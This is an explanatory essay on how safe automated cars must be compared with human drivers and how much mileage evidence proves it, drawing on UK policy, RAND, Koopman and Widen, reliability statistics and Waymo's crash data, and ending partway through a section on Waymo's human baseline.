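British law refers to "careful and competent" drivers. Before Parliament chose that phrase, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had considered two alternatives: a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and the average driver, whom the machine would have to outperform overall. The Department for Transport places the careful and competent driver above the average one because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted, or skilled but not always careful. Its draft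 safety principles would require automated cars to match the careful and competent driver. The consultation closed in September, and the final version should go before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

It is unclear how good a "careful and competent" driver is. In six workshops described in the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), one participant thought half of British drivers met that description, while others would have kept it for the top 5%. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition close to expert level, which would require a driver to be good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) also favours skilled, experienced drivers as the reference, because a weaker driver may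 handle an emergency too badly to be worth copying. It adds that a car can be too cautious to be much use for getting around.

The British draft describes good driving as a set of behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, and sets no target for crashes. Examiners can test behaviour before a car goes on sale, years before crash figures are available. But the department assumes that cars which behave well in tests will also crash less, and only those figures can confirm it.

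### How ten bad drivers can reverse the verdict

Imagine 100 people who each drive a million miles. The figures are invented.

| Drivers | Crashes each | Crashes in total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 experts | 1 | 20 |
| 70 ordinary, sober drivers | 2 | 140 |
| 10 who often drive drunk or distracted | 34 | 340 |
| All 100 | 5 (mean) | 500 |

The median driver has two crashes per million miles, and the 90 sober drivers average about 1.8. A machine that has three crashes over the same distance crashes 40% less often than the mean and 50% more often than the median. It would pass if the law required it to beat the average driver, but fail under every other benchmark.

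Readers of alyssavance's *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about which human drivers a self-driving car should have to match. One commenter, ArthurB, said the standard should be a well-rested, attentive driver, because nobody wants a car that merely beats an average that includes drunk drivers. Douglas_Knight replied that the mean matters if robots replace everyone. In an example with 100 drivers, replacing all of them would cut crashes from 500 to 300, but replacing only the 90 sober ones would raise that group's crashes from 160 to 270.

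The best baseline for predicting harm is therefore the mean performance of the people the machine will replace. Knight pointed out that a driverless taxi would replace the average taxi driver, who probably isn't drunk. But if driverless taxis are cheap, they may also attract drunk or tired people who would otherwise have driven themselves. A company's driverless taxis could then be less safe than its former drivers and still make the city safer.

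The same arithmetic explains some of the public's resistance. Most people rate their own driving as above average, and *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) gives this as the reason that "safer than the average driver" fails to persuade them. Most of them could be right, since 90 of the 100 drivers in the table are better than the mean. Each of those 90 would crash more often if they handed over to the machine, though they would benefit if the other ten did so. Most good drivers could therefore reasonably refuse to use a car that a government had good grounds to approve.

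### Comparing like with like

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, describe a comparison that is biased in the machine's favor. It sets a new automated car on empty city streets in fair weather against human drivers whose cars average 12 years old. The human figures also include driving on dangerous rural roads, in twilight and in snow, and some of the drivers are impaired.

The type of road alone can decide whether a machine seems safer than human drivers. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on highways outside the Interstate system as on the Pennsylvania Turnpike, the state's safest type of road. If people drive half their miles on each, their overall death rate is three times their turnpike rate. A driverless lorry that keeps to the turnpike and is twice as deadly as the people driving there would then seem a third safer than human drivers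 overall. The choice of country matters too, since Koopman and Widen cite figures of one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the UK. On those figures, a car that matched the average American driver would be about 2.6 times as deadly as the average British driver.

The remedy is to weight the human rates by the machine's own mix of work:

B = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

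Here B is the matched human baseline, h is the human rate of harm in each set of conditions, and w is the share of the machine's work done in those conditions. The turnpike lorry does all its work on the turnpike, so B is one.

A comparison in medicine has to account for the case mix, as one in driving has to account for the road. Suppose doctors misread 2% of 500 easy scans and 10% of 500 hard ones, or 6% overall. A machine misreads 3% of 900 easy scans and 12% of 100 hard ones, or 3.9% overall. The machine has the lower overall rate although it is worse at both kinds of scan. With the machine's case mix, the doctors would have misread only 2.8%.

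The data needed for matching are often missing. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo note that public reports of automated-vehicle crashes lack the miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them. The British draft would require human data from comparable places and from drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. To exclude drunk drivers, an analyst has to subtract their miles as well as their crashes, but the police don't record the miles that drunk people drive without crashing. With the table's figures, subtracting the crashes but not the miles would give a baseline of 1.6 instead of 1.8, which would make the standard for the machine slightly too strict.

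Safety equipment is the easiest difference to overlook when comparing human and computer drivers. Koopman and Widen call it a "risk subsidy" when better equipment hides a worse driver. Suppose the existing fleet has 100 crashes over some distance, and new cars with automatic emergency braking would have 70 over the same distance with people driving and 90 with the computer driving. The company can truthfully advertise 10% fewer crashes than the existing fleet, but the automatic braking prevented 30 crashes and the computer added 20. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Noah Goodall that found a similar effect in a supervised system. Early adopters' estimated crash rate was 11% higher with the automation on than off, even though the cars were still said to be much safer than the US fleet.

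A city choosing between old cars with 100 crashes and new driverless ones with 90 would still be right to choose the driverless ones. But if it attributed the difference to the computer, it would be mistaken and would overlook the cheaper option of keeping the drivers and buying better brakes.

### How much safer than a person?

The German Ethics Commission requires automation to reduce harm overall, a standard known as positive risk balance, but doesn't specify by how much. Under the commission's rule 3, technically unavoidable risks can be acceptable once the balance is positive. Koopman and Widen report that German carmakers in particular have adopted positive risk balance as their guide to acceptable safety.

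Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, argued in 2017 for allowing autonomous cars once they are slightly safer than human drivers. Their report, quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, compared allowing wide use of cars 10% safer than current American drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in the long run under every combination of conditions they examined.

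The public seems to want more. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019, first published online in 2018) surveyed 499 people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that they proposed treating cars less safe than human drivers as unacceptable, cars four to five times as safe as tolerable, and cars a hundred times as safe as broadly acceptable. Cars four to five times as safe would cause 75–80% fewer deaths, so the lower end of the public's tolerable range matches the 75% policy that Kalra and Groves thought would lead to more deaths.

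The researchers calculated those multiples from the respondents' answers rather than asking for them directly. Each person considered either human-driven or self-driving cars and said whether they would accept various risks, such as one death a year per 10,000 people. The researchers then calculated the ratio between the levels of risk that the same share of people would accept from each kind of car. Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey in South Korea in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. The average ratio for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. For injuries, it was 4.0 and 2.4.

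These ratios compare two hypothetical levels of risk, and people said they would accept far less risk than they already live with. Half the Korean respondents would accept about one death a year per 100,000 people from human drivers, but the actual rate was 8.5. A self-driving car would have to be 38 times as safe as actual driving in Korea to satisfy half of them. People who insisted on such standards would have stopped travelling by car, so the answers are a better guide to how people compare the two kinds of driver than to what they will tolerate in practice.

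Liu, Wang and Vincent also told Chinese students that a taxi driver or a self-driving car was as safe as human drivers are on average. The students were less willing to accept the risk from the car, and lower trust explained the difference better than fear did. People may therefore demand some of the margin because they doubt the safety figures. If so, the margin should shrink as the evidence improves.

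British surveys reported in Lara Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* suggest that many more people accept automated cars if they are even slightly safer than human drivers. In December 2024, 36.8% of 1,000 respondents said they would use a car as safe as a competent and careful driver, 56.5% a slightly safer one, and about three-quarters a much safer one. In February 2025, support for widespread introduction was almost twice as high for cars that would reduce deaths and serious injuries by 10% as for cars that would not change the number. But respondents had a poor idea of the human baseline, guessing on average that 11,402 people had died or suffered serious injury on British roads in 2023, when the official figure was 29,711.

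Explanation can also change opinions. In the British workshops, the share of participants who thought "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark rose from 37.9% before to 72.6% after. The organisers had shown them a chart that placed the careful and competent driver well above average, and the 84 participants were not a representative sample, so the rise mostly shows that people like the standard once they understand that it is high.

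In a Pew survey from February, 5% of US adults said they had ridden in a driverless car, and 71% said they would be uncomfortable doing so (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Among past riders, 40% would be very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. A ride may reassure people, but people who already felt comfortable were also more likely to take one.

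A large margin also has a technical use. Koopman and Widen suggest that if machines had to be ten times as safe as people, analysts could ignore minor errors in matching. But that standard would exclude machines that are five times as safe, which seems far too strict if better data could settle the matter instead.

### When a lower total is not enough

Koopman and Widen accept that machines should reduce total harm, but call this "necessary but insufficient". One reason is risk transfer, in which total harm falls while harm to some group rises. They quote Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives on balance, but the additional deaths are among pedestrians, who, unlike the passengers, had no say in the use of the car.

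A European Commission ethics report of 2020 recommended that no category of road user should face more risk than before. The British draft is looser and tells developers to avoid "any disproportionate increase". The looser wording is better, because a strict ban would block a system that saved 1,000 occupants but killed 100 more pedestrians. A strict ban would also be almost impossible to satisfy, since anyone who divides road users into enough groups will find one that did worse by chance. But "disproportionate" needs a definition, and a sensible test would be whether the developer could reasonably prevent the extra harm. If slowing down near crossings would save 80 of the 100 pedestrians, the net saving of 900 lives would not justify driving fast there.

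Koopman and Widen also object that a good overall record does not excuse an individual crash. In their example, a car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian while its owner sleeps inside, as the manufacturer had invited the owner to do. A human driver would be to blame, since saving 1,000 lives does not earn anyone "a coupon for one free homicide". They would hold the computer to the same standard and make the manufacturer responsible for meeting it.

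That objection is persuasive about who should pay, but it does not show that the fleet should come off the road. A surgeon who negligently kills a patient may owe damages and still be the best surgeon in the hospital. The objection is much stronger when the company designed the violation. Tesla had to recall cars that did not stop completely at stop signs, and no average safety record could justify behaviour that the company had chosen and could easily change.

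Counting only the crashes a machine causes can also make it look safer than it is. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that are rear-ended twice as often as human-driven cars, perhaps because they brake for no visible reason. The driver behind is at fault every time, so the fleet has a perfect record if the company counts only the crashes its robotaxis caused. The fleet would even pass the Law Commissions' test of a driver who causes no accident through their own fault. Koopman and Widen therefore want machines to do better than human drivers both on crashes the machines cause and on all crashes.

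The concern about fairness extends to the period before the machine is ready. A company might test unreliable prototypes in a poor district, where injured residents would probably receive less compensation. Early deployment can also expose today's road users to extra danger for the benefit of later ones, and a national average would not show either problem.

### The cost of waiting

People keep dying in ordinary cars while regulators work through these conditions. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, by the security specialist Bruce Schneier, quotes a neurosurgeon who made this argument in the *New York Times*. Researchers stop a medical trial early when a treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving patients a placebo, and the surgeon thought driverless cars had reached that point. More than 39,000 Americans had died in crashes the year before the article appeared.

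Schneier contrasts this with the view of a forthcoming book's co-author that regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths as autonomous vehicle trials have had. But as several of his readers replied, drug trials compare deaths among treated patients with deaths in the control group, and people die in trials of good cancer drugs too. A better objection from the drug comparison is that pedestrians, unlike patients, haven't agreed to take part.

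The cost of delay is easy to estimate roughly. If D people die on the roads each year, machines take over a share s of the miles, and they reduce deaths on those miles by a share r, they save about

D × s × r

lives a year. With 39,000 deaths, 1% of the miles and a 10% reduction, that is 39 lives. With 80% of the miles and a 90% reduction, it is about 28,000. A year's delay to a small fleet of slightly better cars therefore costs few lives at first. It costs thousands only if it also postpones the later, much larger fleet.

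Kalra and Groves's results depend heavily on that condition. In one pair of scenarios from RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), cars that are 10% safer than people go on sale in 2020 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070, while cars that have to be nearly perfect go on sale in 2040 and save 580,000. The early cars become nearly perfect by 2035, five years before the others go on sale, because Kalra and Groves expected cars to learn mainly by driving on roads. If developers could learn as quickly from simulation and supervised testing, much of the difference would disappear.

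The 2020 date has passed without such a launch. The choice has also changed, because the 76% lower crash rate that IIHS found for Waymo in Phoenix would just meet a fourfold standard if deaths fell as much as crashes. The delay argument still depends on uncertain future learning for a machine that is 10% better, but not for one that meets the fourfold standard.

The argument also rests on an assumption about public reaction. Kalra herself warned that a backlash against a crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all, and thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly better and nearly perfect. (Her spouse was then president of the driverless-vehicle company Nuro. RAND states that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report.) The British government makes a more modest version of the argument. It expects a standard above "careful and competent"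 to go beyond the UN's rules, slow approvals and so delay the safety benefits.

The estimate also assumes that the machine replaces car journeys of ordinary risk. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* argues that the human driver is the wrong benchmark, citing the transport researcher Todd Litman's figure that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. On that figure, someone who switches from the bus to a driverless taxi would be as safe as before only if the taxi were ten times as safe as a human-driven car.

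## How much evidence shows that a machine is at least as good?

American drivers cover about 92 million miles for each death on the road. A million miles without a death therefore provides almost no evidence about a driverless car's death rate, because ordinary drivers would have a 99% chance of doing the same. Once a regulator has chosen a human baseline, how much evidence a company needs depends mostly on how rare the harm is and how far the machine's performance is from that baseline.

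### The rule of three

The usual model for rare harms is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. If a car causes λ deaths per mile and drives n miles, the expected number of deaths is λn, and the probability of exactly k deaths is

P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k ÷ k!

If a car has driven n miles without a death, the formula reduces to e^(−λn), the probability of that record when the true death rate is λ per mile. The higher the true rate, the less likely the record. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a record with no deaths would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn = 2.996, so the bound is very nearly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. By the same rule, a prescribing system with no serious errors in 300 cases could still have a serious error rate of 1%.

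*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) made an almost identical calculation for driverless cars. The American traffic death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, so the distance is now within reach for at least one company.

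A machine with no deaths must drive three times as far as people drive per death, so the test is longer in safer countries. At Britain's rate of one death per 192 million miles, the test would take 576 million miles. A higher confidence level also makes it longer. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) uses the general formula for the distance, −ln(α)/λ, where λ is the limit on the death rate and α is the accepted chance of passing a machine that is only as good as that limit. The confidence level is 1 − α, not the probability that the machine is safe. With the American death rate, 99% confidence requires 422 million miles. At 50%, which carmakers sometimes use for components, the test would require only 64 million.

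A machine that is safer than people can also fail this test. A car twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. One death during testing is therefore weak evidence that a machine is worse than people, but more miles are then needed to show that it is as good. Reaching the same confidence takes 435 million miles in total after one death and 578 million after two.

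The distances become enormous when the machine is only slightly better. Kalra and Paddock imagined a car with a death rate 20% below the human one. To have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that it was better, the company would have to drive more than 11 billion miles, which would take a hundred cars about 500 years. That 80% is the power of the test, meaning the probability that it detects a real improvement. With 5 billion miles the power would be 50%, so a company with a better car might as well toss a coin. The formula is

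n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (h − λ))²

where h is the human rate, λ is the machine's, and the two numbers correspond to 95% confidence and 80% power. Because the formula squares the gap between the rates, halving a small gap roughly quadruples the distance. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

This is a problem for Kalra's later argument, with Groves, for admitting cars that are 10% safer than people. By the same formula, a company would have to drive such a car about 51 billion miles to show from deaths that it was safer at all. A car five times as safe as people would have an 87% chance of passing this test after 578 million miles. A regulator that admits slightly better cars must therefore rely on evidence other than deaths, or accept that it can't know whether they are better.

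### Better, equal or not much worse

A trial that compares a machine with people can test for superiority, equivalence or non-inferiority. In a superiority test, the machine passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on the better side of zero. An equivalence test requires the interval to stay within a margin on both sides of zero, so a machine can fail by being much better. That suits a replacement part that must behave like the original, but makes little sense for a driver or a doctor. A non-inferiority test requires only that the machine not be worse than the human by more than a margin fixed in advance.

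Finding no significant difference isn't enough to pass any of them. A trial with 20 scans would find no significant difference between a good radiologist and a fairly bad one.

Suppose doctors classify 90% of scans correctly, and a hospital will accept a machine if it can rule out a shortfall of more than three percentage points. It wants a one-sided 5% test, which has at most a 5% chance of passing a machine that is three points worse, and 80% power if the machine is really as accurate as the doctors. The number of scans needed in each group is

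n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,240

The middle bracket measures how much the two groups' scores vary by chance. With groups of that size, the machine passes if it scores no more than about one point below the doctors.

A single hospital could collect 1,240 scans per group, but the number needed depends heavily on the assumptions. Narrowing the margin to one point raises it to about 11,100. With the original margin, the hospital needs about 400 scans per group if the machine's true accuracy is 92%, and about 2,900 if it is 89%.

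A margin of three points allows a machine to make 13 errors per hundred scans where the doctors make ten, which is 30% more. The gap can grow over repeated trials if each new machine has to be non-inferior only to the last one. Accuracy could then fall from 90% to 87% and then 84% while every machine passes. Regulators can prevent this by always comparing new machines with the original human baseline.

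Kalra and Paddock mention that a non-inferiority test might need fewer miles if people expected the car to be better but would accept one that was slightly worse. For their car with 20% fewer deaths, accepting a rate up to 20% above the human one doubles the gap between the car's rate and the limit, which reduces the required distance from 11 billion miles to about 2.8 billion. That is still about ten times what Waymo has driven, and using this test would mean telling the public that 20% more deaths would have been acceptable.

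### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation sets much stricter targets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. They thought it reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Assuming an average speed of 25 mph, American driving is fatal about once in 3.7 million hours, so the aviation target is about 270 times as strict.

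By the rule of three, showing that a system meets a target of one failure per billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

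Fixing faults during testing improves the software, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

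Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if a system has run for t hours without failing, someone with no prior knowledge should give it an even chance of running for another t. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance that it will run for a billion more without failing is about one in a million.

Systems that receive inputs slowly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if testers could run ten inputs a second. Flight controls don't qualify, because they typically handle ten or more inputs a second in normal use. A computer can feed old cases to a prescribing system quickly, but somebody has to establish the right answer to each case, which could take much longer than running the test.

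None of this sets one numerical limit for all software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that other writers had credited them with such a limit. They said that the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. When the evidence is not enough, they saw three honest options: deploy the system with limited confidence, keep it out of service, or relax the requirement and treat the choice as a political decision about acceptable risk.

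They were more critical of setting a target that nobody can verify and then certifying the system by some weaker method. Something similar may be happening with cars. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests about as much road testing for Level 3 cars as for current Level 2 cars. Calculating the Level 3 distance by the Level 2 method would give a distance too long to be feasible. A feasible test is better than none, but passing it would not show that the car meets the original target.

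### Milder harms and simulated miles

Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so a company can measure their rates sooner. These are Kalra and Paddock's figures for the miles needed at 95% confidence.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such events occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
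| Its rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| An improvement on the human rate, if the true rate is 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Using milder harms as a proxy assumes that deaths will fall along with them. Human drivers cause about 71 reported injuries for each death. A machine that halved injuries but caused one death for every 20 injuries, because it avoided minor collisions but occasionally failed to brake at high speed, would cause 77% more deaths than people do. Serious injuries are probably a better proxy than minor vehicle damage, since they result from crashes more like the fatal ones, but they are also rarer.

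Milder harms are also recorded less completely. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate of 103 injuries per 100 million miles, compared with 77 reported. The death rate for human driving fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so the baseline would be out of date by the end of a test that lasted decades.

Simulation can supply almost unlimited test mileage, but that mileage is useful evidence only if the simulated world resembles the real one. *TeraSim* (2025) presents a traffic simulator that can estimate crash rates as well as find individual failures. It was used to test the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes. The estimated crash rate was one every 240 miles, more than 2,000 times the rate for an average human driver.

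The researchers gave the software perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects. A real car has to recognise those things with its sensors, so the test left out an important source of mistakes. If the simulated traffic was realistic, the bad result is still informative, because the software crashed often even with perfect information. A good result would have been little evidence that the complete car was safe.

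Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar view of simulation in 2011. They argued that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but the remaining doubt was whether the test equipment and the method for judging each answer could be trusted. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed many ways to reduce test driving and concluded that all of them had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

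### Counting what the developer already knows

A company usually has some evidence about a car's safety before road testing starts, such as years of simulations and checks on the simple backup system that stops the car in an emergency. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence by starting with a prior probability that the car is safe and updating it as the miles accumulate. But when there are few or no deaths in the data, the result depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor who must specify the prior in full may add assumptions that nobody can justify.

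Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid some of this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car meets an ambitious safety goal. Many complete priors would fit that belief, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer. In their example the goal is a death rate one-hundredth of the human one. If nobody has died, the worst case is that a good car only just meets the goal and a bad one is only just worse than human drivers. The distance needed is then approximately

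n = ln[(c ÷ (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) ÷ θ)] ÷ (h − g)

Here θ is the prior confidence that the car meets the goal, c is the confidence wanted after testing, h is the human death rate and g is the goal. To reach 95% confidence, an assessor who starts at 90% needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 273 million, almost the same as in the ordinary calculation, and one who starts at 10% needs 476 million.

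The reduction in road testing comes entirely from the prior, and an assessor who started at 95% would need none. The source of the 90% therefore matters a great deal, and Littlewood and Strigini offer a way to check it. If a development method has produced n systems and all of them met the standard, someone with no other information should put the chance that the next one will meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes out of eight, and nobody has eight driverless systems known to be a hundred times as safe as people.

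Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence could come instead from a simple backup that engineers can verify by conventional methods. This is more plausible for a slow shuttle, which can nearly always stop safely, than for a car on a motorway, where stopping in the wrong place can cause a crash.

The method requires many more miles after a death. For the assessor who starts at 90%, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million in the ordinary calculation. This is because the least favourable prior is now one in which a good car would be almost perfect. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that this car is bad. A company that chooses this method for its shorter test should have to keep using it after a fatal crash.

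### Failures that happen together

Engineers often make a system more reliable by adding backups. Butler and Finelli consider three separately written programs that vote on each output, so that the system fails only when at least two are wrong. If each program is wrong once in a million runs and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together about three times in a trillion. Testing each program to one in a million is manageable, and the independence assumption lets engineers calculate the system's failure rate without testing it directly.

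The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent, and for software they often aren't. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, different programmers wrote 27 versions of a program, which the researchers ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure makes it more likely that another will fail on the same input. For example, two driving programs from separate companies might both misjudge a cyclist who is carrying a ladder.

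Showing that backups fail independently raises the original problem again, because joint failures can be too rare to appear in testing. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and any two fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. If engineers then assumed independence, they would think the system was about 300 times as reliable as it was. Backups are still worth having, but they can't support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion without other evidence that they fail independently.

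Counting miles is misleading when a common-cause failure can affect a whole fleet. Suppose a software fault strikes every car at once, on average once in ten years, and kills 1,000 people each time. That averages 100 deaths a year, yet the fleet has a 61% chance of getting through its first five years without such a disaster. The relevant trials are years, or perhaps software updates. After five clean years, the rule of three still allows for as many as 0.6 such disasters a year, however many miles the fleet has driven.

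Evidence from ordinary road tests also depends on the miles being independent, because the Poisson model treats each one as a separate trial. A thousand trips along the same avenue in sunshine give a company much less evidence than a thousand varied trips. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that doubt about whether test runs are independent can eventually undermine confidence in a system, even if it never fails.

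### Combining the evidence in a safety case

No single method is enough, so developers combine several in a safety case. A safety case divides a broad claim, such as "the system is adequately safe", into smaller claims that evidence can support, and explains why the smaller claims would justify the broad one. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems for Dstl, the British defence research laboratory.

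The templates also require a search for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the argument. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a trial in which the car failed to detect a pedestrian. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for a claim. For example, every pedestrian in the trial may have worn light clothing. The developer can then run more trials, restrict the operating domain or admit that the doubt remains.

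This is a good way to find weaknesses that a single failure rate would hide. But it relies on reviewers to think of the important doubts and be willing to raise them, which is hard for a developer's own employees. Bloomfield and colleagues say that calculating overall confidence in the argument is still a research topic, and that in many situations people simply judge whether the remaining doubts matter. Even a well-argued safety case can't make up for missing evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that combining a good development record with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

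### New software and new seasons

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, but companies update their software often. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and gets new software every month. Even if a month passes without a death, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 30 deaths per 100 million miles for that version, about 28 times the human rate. Evidence from earlier versions counts only if there is good reason to think that the new one is no worse.

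Companies often release updates to fix faults. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. Someone who wants high confidence in the fix may have to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much further testing a new version needs, depending on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven the necessary 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain, the new version needs no further testing. With 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million more miles, and with 80% confidence, about 170 million more.

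Testing the new version from scratch would take only 69 million miles, less than the last figure, because that test assumes 90% confidence that the new version meets the safety goal. The longer test assumes only 80% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. The company can use the shorter test if it can justify the stronger belief, which may be reasonable after a small change to the map display but not after retraining the whole driving system.

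Conditions can also change while the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven through a winter without failing and must now be assessed for summer in the same city. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios provide only about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. Adding them to 200 summer scenarios without a failure raises confidence in the car from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds very little.

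That example favours the company because the car moves to easier conditions. If the car had passed its tests in summer, the company could not make the same argument for using it in winter.

One practical response is to release each change gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation accumulates. This limits the harm if the software is bad. A version five times as deadly as human drivers would cause its first death after about 18 million miles on average, so a fleet limited to a million miles would probably kill nobody. The company would also learn little about the death rate from so few miles, so at that stage it would have to look for injuries and near misses.

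### Repeated looks and missing records

A company can improve its chance of passing by extending the test whenever the results are bad. Suppose its car is exactly as deadly as human drivers. If it commits to a single test of 275 million miles without a death, it has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If it instead extends the test to 435 million miles after one death, using the limit of one death meant for a test planned at that length from the start, its chance rises to 7.6%. A further extension to 578 million miles, with two deaths allowed, raises it to 9.4%.

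Betschinske and colleagues also warn that extending a test increases the number of false passes. A company can keep the total risk of a false pass at 5% by choosing the checkpoints before the test starts and applying a stricter threshold at each one. Medical researchers do this routinely. The company can then stop early if the machine is clearly good or clearly dangerous, though the test takes somewhat longer in the cases between.

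Publishing only good results can also make a machine look safer than it is. If 20 companies each drove 275 million miles with cars exactly as deadly as human drivers, on average one of them would finish without a death. If only that company published its results, readers would see what looked like strong evidence of safety. Selective reporting by city can mislead too, whether a company leaves out a bad result or a critic quotes nothing else. IIHS found Waymo's crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers overall but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

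Some records are also too coarse to use safely. Salako and Muhammad describe a monitor that decides whether to let a car continue or to intervene. In their example, two of its 50,000 decisions are needless interventions and two are missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", a reader could not tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that even an assessor who tries to use such data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

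The public crash reports leave out mileage, so studies of crash rates can cover only the operators that publish it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the types of crash that driverless cars and people have, which lets it cover every company that files crash reports with the US regulator. But this comparison can't show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than people do. Regulators could solve the problem by requiring every operator to report its miles along with its crashes, which should take little extra work because the cars already record how far they drive.

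## What does the crash record of driverless cars show?

Waymo publishes how far its cars drive in each city, so most of the public evidence on whether driverless cars are safer than people comes from its fleet. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that, compared with people driving the same distance in the same places, its cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 82% fewer that caused any injury and 82% fewer that set off an airbag.

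### How Waymo calculates the human baseline

Waymo starts with police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven little. It then makes two adjustments.

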